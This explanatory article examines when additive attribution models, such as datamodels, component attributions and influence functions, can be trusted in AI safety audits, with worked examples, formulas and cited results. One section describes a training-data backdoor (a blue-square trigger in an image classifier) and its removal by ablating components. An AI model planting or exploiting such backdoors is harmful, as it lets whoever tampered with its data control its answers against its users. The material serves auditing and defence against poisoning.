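# When additive models of interventions can be trusted in AI safety audits

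## What an additive model of interventions claims

An additive model of interventions predicts how an AI system would behave if someone removed parts of its training data or switched off parts of its network. It assigns each part a fixed score and predicts the effect of removing several parts by adding their scores. Researchers build these models for attribution, the attempt to trace a system's behavior back to its sources. Safety auditors can use them to estimate which training documents or parts of the network are responsible for a language model's dangerous answers, since nobody can test every combination.

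In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) further trained a language model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45 percent of its answers to a broad set of test questions were harmful. All the examples were bad advice, so sorting good advice from bad could not show which ones caused the harmful answers. The researchers instead scored each example by its estimated influence on those answers.

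### Units, outcomes and scores

A unit is whatever an investigator removes or disables as a whole. For training data, *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists units ranging from single tokens (words or fragments of words) through single examples and groups of examples to whole domains of text. Inside a network, the unit is a component, such as an attention head, which carries information from one position in a text to another, or a filter in an image classifier, which responds to a small visual pattern. Intervening on a unit means leaving it out of training or disabling it in the finished network.

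The outcome function takes the set of units left in place and returns the measured behavior. Paulo and colleagues put 44 questions to each model, collected ten answers to each question, and had a second language model grade every answer from 0 to 9. Their outcome was the share of answers graded below 3. A different cutoff would define a different outcome function, though they report that small changes to the cutoff had little effect on their results.

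With n units, a list of zeros and ones z = (z₁, z₂, …, zₙ) records which units are in place: zᵢ is 1 if unit i is present and 0 if it is absent. The outcome function is then f(z). It has 2ⁿ possible inputs, which for 5,900 examples is a number with 1,777 digits. An additive model replaces all of this with n + 1 numbers:

g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ

The constant b is the predicted outcome with no units present, and wᵢ is the score of unit i. Adding unit i changes the prediction by wᵢ regardless of which other units are present, and removing a set of units lowers the prediction by the sum of their scores. How closely g follows f is an open question in any application.

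Investigators get their scores by regression on measured interventions, from derivatives, or by averaging a unit's effect over many combinations. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) proves that summing any fixed list of scores to predict the effect of a subset gives an additive model, however the scores were calculated. Only recomputing the scores after each removal avoids this. Summing itself therefore assumes what *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) identifies as independence, meaning that each example contributes the same amount regardless of the other examples in the group.

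### Leaving out data and disabling components

*Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) set up this formalism for training data. In that paper, z records which examples went into training, and f(z) is the result of training a model on those examples and testing it. The paper calls a surrogate for f a datamodel, and an additive surrogate a linear datamodel. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Mądry, 2024) applied the same formula to the components of a trained network. There, z records which components still work, and f(z) is the network's output after the others are ablated, which means their weights or activations are overwritten with zeros or some other stand-in value. The paper calls the resulting list of scores a component attribution. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*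 (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) argues that the two fields use much the same techniques and differ mainly in what they attribute behavior to. This is right about the mathematics, but the interventions themselves differ a good deal in how much computation they take and in what they mean.

For training data, each value of f requires at least one training run. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 small image classifiers on random halves of a set of 50,000 pictures. At 17 seconds a run, that would take one graphics processor about 59 days, and these networks are tiny compared with language models. *LoRIF* (2026), a paper on making data attribution more efficient, describes 2,550 training runs of GPT-2 small, an early language model, to measure the effect of removing each of just 50 examples. The measurement averaged over 50 random starting points, with one run on the full data and 50 runs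 with one example missing for each starting point.

Ablation requires only forward passes, in which the trained network processes an input once. Shah and colleagues measured 50,000 random ablations of an image classifier with 2,306 filters and 200,000 of a larger one with 82,944 components, without retraining either.

Ablating a component takes less compute than retraining a model without a document, but it measures something different. The retrained model's weights are fitted only to the remaining data. An ablated network was trained with the component in place, so its other parts keep weights that suit the component's normal output. For this reason, Shah and colleagues insist that ablation is not removal. Overwriting a component pushes the activations, the numbers that the parts of a network pass to one another, away from their usual range, and a component attribution predicts the effect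 of this change.

Much then depends on the value that replaces the activation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state for a component. Replacing the activation with its average over some set of inputs is milder because, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, the average preserves information that stays constant across those inputs and deletes only what varies.

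*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which ablating a component does damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the harm caused when the replacement value passes misleading or incoherent information to later parts of the network. To isolate deletion, Li and Janson searched for the constant replacement value that hurts performance least. On a name-completion task in GPT-2 small, the effect of using this constant for the median component was 11.1 percent of the effect of using zero and 33.0 percent of the effect of using the component's average value. They argue that all of the excess is spoofing, so most of the importance measured by zero ablation may be an artifact of using zero.

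Ablation can also understate a component's importance. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied neurons that push against an important component's signal even in the intact network. Ablating the component also removes this opposition, so the behavior partly survives. The paper places every ablation on a scale where +1 is the intact signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal reversed. Zero and average-value ablation fall at different points on this scale for different prompts, so investigators who use them do not control how much of the signal they remove. A component score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the ablation method. Even then, the score describes a finished network with a part overwritten, and a network trained without that part could behave quite differently.

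### Two documents that do the same work

Suppose that a training set holds two near-duplicate documents, each with full instructions for something dangerous. Either one is enough to teach a model the instructions. Let the outcome be 1 if the trained model gives the instructions when asked, and 0 if it does not. Then

f(z) = z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂

where the last term takes back the 1 that a plain sum would count twice. Now suppose instead that each document holds half of the instructions and the model needs both halves. In that case f(z) = z₁z₂.

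| Document 1 | Document 2 | Either suffices: z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂ | Both needed: z₁z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 0 | 0 |
| present | absent | 1 | 0 |
| absent | present | 1 | 0 |
| present | present | 1 | 1 |

No additive model reproduces either column. In any additive model, g(1,1) + g(0,0) = g(1,0) + g(0,1), because both sides equal 2b + w₁ + w₂. In both columns the left side is 1, but the right side is 2 for the duplicates and 0 for the half-documents.

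The left side minus the right side is the interaction between the two units, which is how much their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. The duplicates have an interaction of −1. This is redundancy, where one unit can produce the other's effect, so removing either alone changes little. The half-documents have an interaction of +1. This is complementarity, where the units have an effect only, or mainly, when present together.

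Heidari and colleagues show that, for any number of units, every outcome function has a unique expansion into a constant, a term for each unit, a term for each pair of units, a term for each triple, and so on. In an additive model, all terms for pairs and larger groups are zero. Redundancy and complementarity can also occur together. If a harmful answer requires two facts, and each fact has two sources in the training data, the outcome is (z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂)(z₃ + z₄ − z₃z₄), which expands to include a term involving all four documents.

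An auditor who deletes either one of the duplicates and retrains will see no change, and may wrongly clear both. Deleting either one of the half-documents ends the behavior, so each appears to account for all of it. Methods that score documents separately and then sum the scores can also over-count near-duplicates. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) traces this weakness to the interactions that such methods discard.

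### Four claims an auditor might make

A list of scores can seem to support claims of very different strength, the weakest being that certain units rank highest. For single units, this claim does not require additivity. An auditor can rank documents by the effect of deleting each one alone, or by any other well-defined quantity, even when interactions are widespread. Ranking by single deletions would put the two duplicates at the bottom, which is accurate but unhelpful. The auditor does need additivity to treat the top of the list as the most influential *set*. If effects add up, the 100 documents with the highest scores are the most influential set of that size, but otherwise a different 100 may matter more.

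An effect-size claim, which states how large a unit's effect is, requires more. In the example, document 1 has an effect of 1 when its duplicate is absent and 0 when the duplicate is present, so its effect has no single value. The claim can still be sound without additivity if it specifies the circumstances, as in "with all the other data in place, deleting this document lowers the rate of harmful answers by three points." The auditor needs additivity to apply that number in other circumstances.

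An additive model can rank interventions well and still get the sizes of their effects wrong. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) cites work from 2019 in which summed scores ranked the effects of removing groups of examples well but got the magnitudes badly wrong. The duplicates show how this can happen. If both documents have the same positive score, the sums rank "both present" above "one present" above "none present." The true outcomes never reverse that order, but the second document adds nothing to the first, so the sums overstate the effect of having both.

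Most auditors want to establish the removal claim, that *removing this set will remove the behavior*. Only one value of f matters for this claim, the one with the whole set removed, and an auditor can establish it by retraining without the set, which requires no additive model. To derive the claim from scores, the auditor needs the sum to be right for that particular set, in size as well as in order. Paulo and colleagues' scores ranked the examples usefully, but removing the highest-ranked ones did not remove the behavior. Removing the 20 percent of examples with the highest influence lowered the harmful-answer rate only from about 45 to about 40 percent, while removing the 20 percent with the lowest influence raised it to almost 55.

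The last claim, exhaustiveness, is that *nothing outside this set matters*, whichever combination of outside units is present. It does not follow from the removal claim. In the half-documents example, removing document 1 is enough to end the behavior, but document 2 also matters. If effects add up, the exhaustiveness claim means that every outside score is zero, which an auditor can check from the list. If they don't, a unit can score zero only because another unit would have the same effect without it. Even without interactions, many very small scores can add up to a large effect. For example, 5,000 outside examples with a score of 0.0001 each would together move the harmful-answer rate by 50 percentage points. A developer who reports having found and removed the cause of a behavior makes the removal claim and usually implies the exhaustiveness claim too.

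### What has to be fixed before a score means anything

*Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) draws the general lesson from recent work in the field that researchers should decide which quantity they want to estimate before choosing how to approximate it. For additive models, this decision has two main parts.

An additive model that cannot be right for every subset can still be nearly right on average over some distribution of subsets, so its measured accuracy depends on which distribution is used. Investigators usually draw subsets at random at a chosen inclusion rate p, the share of units that they keep. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) formalizes this by keeping each unit independently with probability p, whereas Ilyas and colleagues keep an exact fraction. With independent draws at p = 0.9, both duplicates survive in 81 percent of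 subsets, exactly one survives in 18 percent, and neither survives in 1 percent. If a model is wrong about what happens when both are gone, which is the case the auditor cares about, the error will barely affect its score on these subsets. At p = 0.5, both are gone in 25 percent of subsets.

Published work uses very different inclusion rates. Ilyas and colleagues trained on random subsets of between 10 and 75 percent of the data. Shah and colleagues fitted their scores with 5 or 10 percent of the components disabled at a time, which is an inclusion rate of 95 or 90 percent. The rate affects what an investigator finds. For one test image, a datamodel fitted at 10 percent identified a group of near-duplicates in the training data that a datamodel fitted at 50 percent missed, but for some other images the higher rate worked better. Ilyas and colleagues also caution that accuracy on random subsets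 doesn't guarantee accuracy on deliberately chosen ones, although the predictions were still accurate on such subsets in their own image experiments.

The other part is whether the claim concerns one training run or the average over many. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data can produce models that behave differently. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) writes this out as

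observed outcome = expected outcome over runs + training noise

where the noise averages to zero. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show what this does to prediction. The expected squared error of any attribution method splits into a reducible part, which is the squared gap between the prediction and the average outcome, and an irreducible part, which is the variance between runs. No score attached to a training example can account for the irreducible part. Their alternative is to fix the random seed, and with it the starting weights and the order of the data. Training then becomes deterministic, the noise disappears, and the question becomes how *this* model would have turned out on different data.

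Which version an auditor needs depends on the purpose. An inquiry into an incident with a released model is about that model, so the fixed-seed question fits. A developer who intends to retrain on cleaned data wants to know about future runs, so the average is the better guide. *f-INE* (2025) warns that deleting data because it seemed to have little influence in a single run may have bad results in later runs. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each condition, combining four sets of starting weights with three orderings of the data, so their results describe an average. Component attributions do not require this choice because they start from one trained network. Their findings are about that network, and a retrained one would not necessarily use the same attention heads for the same functions.

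An average can also leave out variation between training runs that matters for safety. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as a draw from a distribution of possible models and ask how the data affect the whole distribution. They found training examples whose removal barely changes the average output but greatly changes how much the output varies from run to run. An average harmful-answer rate of 5 percent could mean that every run yields a model that gives harmful answers 5 percent of the time, or that one run in twenty yields a model that always gives them. A developer who trains once and releases the result can't tell from the average which is true.

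## Fitting a linear model to measured interventions

The most direct way to score units is to measure the outcome on many random subsets of them and fit an additive model to the measurements. An investigator draws subsets at a chosen inclusion rate, leaves only those units in place, and records the outcome. A linear regression of the outcomes on the lists of zeros and ones that encode the subsets then gives each unit a coefficient, which is its score. The investigator then measures the outcome on fresh subsets and compares it with the sum of the scores for each subset. This tests additivity, but only for subsets like those used in the fitting.

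### Random subsets of training data

Ilyas and colleagues carried out this procedure in 2022 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes. They fitted a separate additive model for every picture, since the training images that help a network recognize one picture may do nothing for another. They could use the same trained networks for all of these models by running each network on every picture. Besides the 300,000 networks for random halves of the data, they trained 600,000 on three-quarters, 750,000 on a fifth and 1.5 million on a tenth. They trained another 825,000 for a second set of experiments on satellite images.

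Ilyas and colleagues recorded each network's correct-class margin, which is its raw score for the right class minus its highest raw score for any wrong class. The margin is positive when the network is right, and its size shows how clear the decision was. Recording only whether each network was right would have left the regression no variation to explain for more than 30 percent of the test pictures, because each of those pictures was classified correctly by every network or by none. Of the outcomes they tried, only the margin followed a bell curve when they trained 200 networks on one fixed subset, and such a distribution suits least-squares regression.

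To fit the scores they used the lasso, a regression that minimizes

average squared error + λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

The second term penalizes large scores and sets many scores to exactly zero, which assumes that only some of the training images matter for any one picture. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty, λ, separately for each picture by checking predictions on held-out subsets. Without the penalty, the regression fitted noise. An unpenalized fit to 300,000 networks predicted fresh subsets worse than a fit to 10,000 networks with a well-chosen penalty.

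The choice of outcome and estimator strongly affects how well the fitted model predicts. A simpler estimator than the lasso subtracts the average outcome without an image from the average outcome with it. With 100,000 networks and correctness as the outcome, the sums of these differences had a rank correlation of 0.053 with the true outputs. Using margins instead of correctness raised the correlation to 0.213, and also replacing the simpler estimator with the lasso raised it to 0.320.

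The paper's best-known result is a correlation above 0.99, which Ilyas and colleagues found by training 100 networks on each fresh subset and comparing the sums with the average margins. This figure is higher than 0.32 partly because averaging over 100 runs removes most of the training noise. It was also calculated across many test pictures at once. Some pictures have higher margins than others whatever the training subset, and an additive model can capture those differences with its constant b alone. The 0.32 is an average of correlations calculated separately for each picture. Ilyas and colleagues do show a clear linear relation for individual pictures too, but 0.99 overstates how well the scores predict the effect of changing the data for a given picture.

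### Removing chosen images

An auditor wants to remove specific examples rather than random halves of a dataset. Ilyas and colleagues also deleted between 10 and 1,280 training images at a time, chosen in five ways, and retrained 20 networks for each deletion. The summed scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the measured changes in margin on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite images. These figures pool deletions of very different sizes, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, but they are still good evidence that the sums predicted the effects of deleting subsets unlike those used in the fitting.

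The researchers then estimated how many training images they would have to remove to make networks misclassify a given picture. They removed the highest-scoring images in increasing numbers, retrained each time, and interpolated to find the point where the average margin fell to zero. For about half of 300 test pictures, the estimate was 250 images or fewer. When they retrained without the estimated number of images, the networks misclassified only 67 percent of the pictures on average. Removing 20 percent more images raised this to 92 percent. So even where the scores predicted well, the removal estimates had to be checked by retraining.

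In another test that bears on exhaustiveness, Ilyas and colleagues removed up to 2,560 randomly chosen images with a score of zero, and the margin hardly changed. This is limited evidence that the zero-scored images did not matter, because if several of them were redundant with one another, a random draw would rarely remove the whole group.

Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, used the same kind of scores for machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples. They subtracted the scores of those examples from the network's output and compared the result with networks retrained without them. The two matched closely on image classifiers, including for sets of examples that were not random. They also varied the number of networks used to compute the scores from 1,000 to 40,000. Predictions on random subsets kept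 improving over this range, but the quality of unlearning began to level off, so small, specific removals may need fewer training runs than predictions on random subsets do.

Georgiev and colleagues also found that multiplying every score by about 0.9 improved the results slightly. Redundancy among similar images could explain this. The regression averages an image's effect over subsets that lack many of the images similar to it, and the image probably contributes less when all of them are present.

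### What a fitted coefficient measures

*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* proves what the regression yields when the number of subsets is unlimited. The theorem assumes that each unit is included independently with probability p and that f is already averaged over training runs. Without a penalty, each coefficient then equals the average change in f from adding that unit to a random subset of the others, drawn at the same rate. The residual, which is the mean squared error of the best additive model, equals the sum of the squared weights of all the interaction terms.

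To state this in symbols, first rescale each zᵢ to have mean 0 and variance 1:

uᵢ = (zᵢ − p) / √(p(1 − p))

In these variables, the expansion from the previous section gives each set S of units a coefficient c_S times the product of its uᵢ:

f(z) = Σ c_S ∏ uᵢ (sum over all sets S, product over the units i in S)

The products for different sets are uncorrelated, so the terms for single units can't account for any of the variation in the terms for pairs or larger groups. It follows that

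wᵢ = c_{i} / √(p(1 − p)) = average of [f with unit i present − f with unit i absent]

residual = sum of c_S² over all sets S with two or more units

In the previous section's example of two duplicate documents, adding one changes the outcome only if the other is absent, which happens with probability 1 − p, so each has a score of 1 − p. Their interaction leaves a residual of p²(1 − p)².

| Inclusion rate p | Score of each duplicate | Predicted effect of removing both | True effect of removing both | Residual |
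|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 0.0081 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.0081 |

At a rate of 0.9, the residual is tiny, but the sum of the scores predicts only a fifth of the true effect of removing both documents. At 0.5, the predicted effect is correct, but the additive model is still off by 0.25 on each of the four outcomes. For the two half-documents, each score is p, so the predicted effect rises with p instead of falling, from 0.2 to 1.8. These are all the best possible additive fits, so more data would not improve them.

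The same reasoning explains why Ilyas and colleagues fitted scores at several rates. When a test picture has many similar training images, a high rate always leaves enough of them in the subset, so each gets a score near zero even if together they matter a lot. At a low rate, most of the group is missing from some subsets, and the regression divides the effect among its members. But low rates work badly for an unusual picture that depends on two or three training images, because the regression spreads the effect over many other missing images.

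The lasso changes the coefficients in a simple way. With unlimited subsets, its scores are

wᵢ(lasso) = sign(wᵢ) × max(|wᵢ| − λ / (2p(1 − p)), 0)

The lasso moves every score toward zero by the same amount, and any score smaller than that amount becomes exactly zero. A score of zero therefore means that the effect was below this threshold, but not necessarily zero. A lasso with a threshold above 0.0001 would give all 5,000 weak examples from the previous section a score of zero, and so predict that removing them together changes nothing.

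*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* suggests that interactions were small enough for the sums to work on images partly because of the choice of outcome. Suppose a network classifies a picture correctly whenever more than half of a certain group of training images is present. At inclusion rates above one half, removing a single image almost never matters, but removing many of them does. The paper proves that the effect of removing many can exceed the sum of the single effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the number removed. Suppose instead that the probability of a correct answer follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as more of the group is present. The probability still levels off near 1, but its log-odds, log(probability / (1 − probability)), are exactly additive. The correct-class margin is close to a log-odds, whereas a harmful-answer rate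 is a probability, so an additive model that works for margins may not work for harmful-answer rates. Converting the rates to log-odds may help, although a rate of exactly 0 or 1 has no finite log-odds.

The paper also estimated the residual for 1,000 test pictures without fitting the scores. For almost half of them, the residual was less than 10 percent of the average squared outcome. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the average squared outcome includes the square of the mean. A picture with a large average margin therefore gets a low percentage even if none of the variation between subsets is additive. This may partly explain why the fit looked best for pictures that networks classified with confidence, and much worse for borderline ones.

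### Random ablations of components

In 2024, Shah and colleagues applied the procedure to the components of trained networks, calling it COAR (component attribution via regression). They zeroed random subsets of the components, recorded the correct-class margin each time, and fitted the scores by ordinary regression without a penalty. Their main experiments covered three image classifiers, one trained on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet.

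| Network | Training data | Components | Share ablated at a time | Random ablations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

For each test picture, Shah and colleagues calculated the correlation between the summed scores and the measured margins on fresh random ablations, then averaged the correlations. On the ResNet-50, with 5 percent of the filters ablated, the average was 0.65. The best of the four alternatives they tried, which was to score filters by ablating them one at a time, reached 0.34.

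The theorem helps explain this difference. One-at-a-time ablation measures a filter's effect with every other filter working, but the test disables 1,136 filters at once. COAR's scores estimate average effects under those conditions, so the test favors them. The low figure for one-at-a-time ablation still matters to auditors because the method resembles activation patching, a common interpretability technique that intervenes on individual activations to estimate their effects. Here, its scores were poor predictors of what happens when many components fail together.

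A correlation of 0.65 also means that, for a typical picture, the sums leave more than half of the variance unexplained, since 0.65 squared is 0.42. The network is fixed, so the rest of the variance can't come from training noise and must come from interactions or from errors in the estimated scores. On the CIFAR-10 network, using a fifth as many ablations lowered the correlation only from about 0.70 to 0.65, which suggests that interactions account for most of the unexplained variance there. The ResNet-50 had only about four measurements per score, so estimation error may matter more in its result.

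Predictions got worse as the ablations moved away from those used in the fitting. On the CIFAR-10 network, the fitting used ablations of 10 percent of the filters. The correlation was 0.74 at that share, 0.70 at 12.5 percent and 0.68 at 15 percent. In a separate comparison on the ResNet-50, scores fitted at 5 percent were better at predicting small ablations, and those fitted at 10 percent were better at predicting larger ones. The decline is small, but in all of these tests the ablations were random and most of the network still worked, so the tests do not show how well the sums predict the effect of disabling a chosen group of components that work closely together.

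Shah and colleagues also tried COAR on two language models. For GPT-2, they measured how strongly the model favored the correct next token in simple stories, and the correlation was 0.89 with 1 percent of the components ablated and 0.83 with 5 percent. For Phi-2, a more recent model that answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.58. The additive model worked in both cases, but considerably better in the first. Neither outcome was a harmful behavior, and both models are very small by the standards of 2026.

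### Ablating a backdoor

One of Shah and colleagues' experiments resembles a safety audit. They trained a ResNet-18 on a version of CIFAR-10 in which half of the airplane pictures had a small blue square. The network learned to treat the square as a sign of an airplane. This is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that lets someone who tampers with the training data control a model's answers. Adding the square to test pictures cut accuracy from 89 to 37 percent.

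To find the components responsible, the researchers took ten pictures with and without the square and compared each component's scores on the two versions. They then ablated the 25 components, about 1 percent of the total, that appeared most harmful on the pictures with the square. Accuracy on pictures with the square rose from 37 to 84 percent, while accuracy on clean pictures changed by at most 1 percentage point.

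This is a useful repair, and measuring accuracy after the ablation shows that it works. But its success is weaker evidence that the scores are accurate than the correlations above, because the edit tests only one combination of components. The edit can succeed if the scores rank enough of the right components near the top, even if they get the sizes of the effects badly wrong. Accurate scores would also have to predict the effects of ablating many other combinations, including those that leave the backdoor working.

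A successful edit also doesn't show that the backdoor is located in the ablated components. If the signal from the blue square passes through several layers in turn, blocking it in any one of them would stop it, just as deleting either half-document ends the behavior. A very different set of 25 components might have worked equally well. The researchers also knew the trigger in advance, so they could make matching pairs of pictures, which an auditor searching for an unknown backdoor can't do.

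Researchers disagree about how closely finding a behavior and editing it are connected. Shah and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Hase and others that locating a factual association inside a language model does not necessarily help with editing it, and present their own edits as evidence of a closer connection. The two results are compatible, because locating a behavior accurately is neither necessary nor sufficient for editing it well.

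### Cost and smaller proxy models

The main obstacle to fitting scores for training data is the number of training runs. Ordinary regression generally needs at least as many measurements as coefficients. For the 5,900 examples of bad career advice that Paulo and colleagues studied, that would mean more than 5,900 fine-tuning runs, and many more to average out the noise. The lasso can work with fewer runs if only a small share of the examples matter. An auditor can also reduce the number of runs by scoring larger units, such as whole sources of documents, but nobody can retrain a frontier language model from scratch thousands of times.

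Later work has therefore mostly looked for ways to get the same kind of scores with less computation. Georgiev and colleagues tried TRAK, a method based on derivatives, which took a thousandth of the computation but gave less accurate predictions. Others have tried to improve the surrogate. Heidari and colleagues, for example, added interaction terms in 2026.

Another way to save computation is to fit the scores on a small proxy model and apply them to the large one. Ilyas and colleagues found that scores fitted on a small image network also predicted the effects of removals on a larger one, though less accurately. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets and checked whether a dataset that lowered the loss (prediction error) of a small model also lowered that of the largest. For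 a proxy trained with 175 times less computation than the largest model, the losses were generally highly correlated across the datasets, even on some tests where small models did no better than random guessing. With 370 times less computation, the correlation was poor on two of the six test sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both consist of factual questions.

These results compare whole datasets, such as Wikipedia and a different source, which differ far more than two copies of one dataset with and without a few documents. The experiment therefore does not show that small and large models respond alike to the removals an auditor would consider. Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution scores directly, but only on image classifiers and with scores from TRAK instead of regression. On ImageNet, they measured the rank correlation between summed scores and the outputs of large networks retrained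 on random subsets. It was 0.21 when the scores came from the large network itself and no lower than 0.19 when they came from proxies up to 1,000 times smaller. The proxies did almost as well as the large network, but all of these correlations are low, and Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate scores might depend more on model size.

If a small proxy model never produces harmful answers, its harmful-answer rate is zero on every subset, and the regression has no variation to fit. The model's loss on a fixed set of harmful answers still varies, so an auditor could measure that instead. The auditor could then retrain the larger model at least once to check that removing the highest-scoring documents changes its answers.

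## Estimating effects from derivatives with influence functions

An influence function estimates a training example's effect without removing it. An investigator calculates how the outcome would change if the example counted very slightly less in training, then extrapolates to leaving it out. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. The method needs one trained model instead of thousands, but it predicts effects instead of measuring them, and the predictions depend on assumptions that large neural networks violate.

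### From a small change in weight to a score

Until now, zᵢ has been 1 if example i was in the training set and 0 if it was not. Let it now be any number from 0 to 1, and let it multiply the example's loss. Training then looks for the parameters θ (the network's weights) that minimize

J(θ) = (z₁L₁(θ) + z₂L₂(θ) + … + zₙLₙ(θ)) / n

where Lᵢ(θ) is the loss on example i. At zᵢ = 0.99, the example counts slightly less than the others. The outcome is f(z) = m(θ), where m measures the behavior of the model that training produces. The derivation needs m to change smoothly with the parameters, which a harmful-answer rate counted from graded samples does not. Investigators usually measure the log-probability of a fixed answer instead.

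The next step is to work out how θ moves when zᵢ changes. At the minimum, the gradient of J is zero. Changing zᵢ upsets this balance, and the parameters have to move until the gradient is zero again. For a very small change, the movement is

dθ/dzᵢ = −H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ(θ) / n

Here ∇Lᵢ(θ) is the gradient of the example's loss, and H is the Hessian of J, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of H makes the movement large in directions where the loss is nearly flat and small in directions where it curves sharply.

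Multiplying this movement by the gradient of m turns it into a change in the outcome, which is the example's score:

wᵢ = ∂f/∂zᵢ = −∇m(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ(θ) / n

Removing the example takes zᵢ from 1 to 0, so the predicted change in the outcome is −wᵢ.

Both calculations assume a small change. The formula for the movement uses the Hessian and gradients of the model trained on all the data, although these change as examples are removed. The formula for the score extends the slope of m in a straight line, although the outcome may curve. It also implies that adding a second copy of an example matters as much as removing the only copy, which can't be right for a document that a model can learn from one copy.

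The scores add up for the same reason. Every example's gradient is multiplied by the same H⁻¹ and ∇m, so the prediction for a group is the sum of the predictions for its members. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* points out that this additivity comes from the first-order approximation, and that the actual effects of retraining need not be additive. Second-order corrections relax the additivity by adding terms for pairs of examples.

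A small example shows how the error arises. The training data are 100 numbers, 75 zeros and 25 ones, and the model is a single number θ fitted by least squares, with Lᵢ = (θ − xᵢ)²/2. The best θ is the average, 0.25. The Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing one of the ones will lower θ by 0.75/100 = 0.0075, close to the actual drop of about 0.0076. For removing all 25 ones, it predicts a drop of 25 × 0.0075 = 0.1875, but θ actually falls by 0.25, to zero. The outcome is θ itself, so the error doesn't come from curvature in the outcome. It arises because the formula uses the loss curvature of all 100 examples, when the remaining 75 supply only three-quarters of it.

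The two duplicate documents from the first section give a more extreme case. If f(z) = z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂ also holds for fractional weights, the slope in z₁ with all the data in place is 1 − z₂ = 0. Both documents get a score of zero, and so does the pair. Each half-document gets a score of 1, so the predicted effect of removing both is 2 instead of 1. The regression scores approach these values as the inclusion rate approaches 1.

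### Groups of examples in simple models

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019), Koh, Ang and colleagues tested summed influence on logistic regression, a simple classifier whose training loss has a single minimum. For each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups, each containing 0.25 to 25 percent of the training examples, and retrained the model without each group. They tried to make the approximation fail by choosing examples that shared a feature, clustered together or strongly influenced the same test case.

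The sums still ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. Because the groups differed a hundredfold in size, some of this agreement probably reflects size alone. The predicted effects were usually too small, sometimes by a lot, except for groups whose removal lowered the test loss.

Koh and colleagues also derived the size of the error for k identical copies of one example. To a close approximation,

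true effect = predicted effect / (1 − kc)

where c is the share of the relevant curvature that each copy supplies. In the example with 100 numbers, c is 1/100 and k is 25, so the true effect is 1/0.75 times the prediction. The error becomes large when few of the remaining examples resemble those removed. An auditor could easily meet this case, since a handful of similar documents may be a model's only source for some dangerous procedure.

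Koh and colleagues' analysis does not guarantee even the ranking in general. They constructed groups in synthetic data for which the summed influence had the wrong sign, and they left open why the estimates were so much better on real data and whether the same would be true for neural networks.

### What the estimate means for a deep network

The derivation of influence functions assumes that the training loss has a unique minimum and that training reaches it. A large network has many sets of parameters that fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before it reaches any minimum. The Hessian may then have no inverse or have negative eigenvalues, so the formula no longer describes retraining.

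Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random weights and may end at a different minimum, whereas the estimate describes movement from the trained weights.
- Investigators add a damping term λ to make the matrix invertible, which amounts to a penalty for moving away from the trained weights.
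- If training stopped early, retraining to a minimum changes the model for reasons unrelated to the missing example.
- The estimate is linear, but the real response is not.
- Calculating the inverse exactly takes too much computation, so investigators approximate it.

On every neural network they tried, the first three parts were much larger than the last two. They concluded that influence functions accurately estimate something other than the effect of retraining, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). To calculate it for example i, they start from the trained parameters θˢ and minimize

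(average change in the model's predictions) − Lᵢ(θ) / n + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term is a Bregman divergence, a measure of distance derived from the loss function, and it keeps the model's predictions on the training data close to what they were. The middle term raises the loss on example i, and the last term keeps the parameters close to their original values. The corresponding score replaces H with G + λI, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix. This matrix approximates the Hessian by treating the network's outputs as linear in its parameters, so it never has negative curvature.

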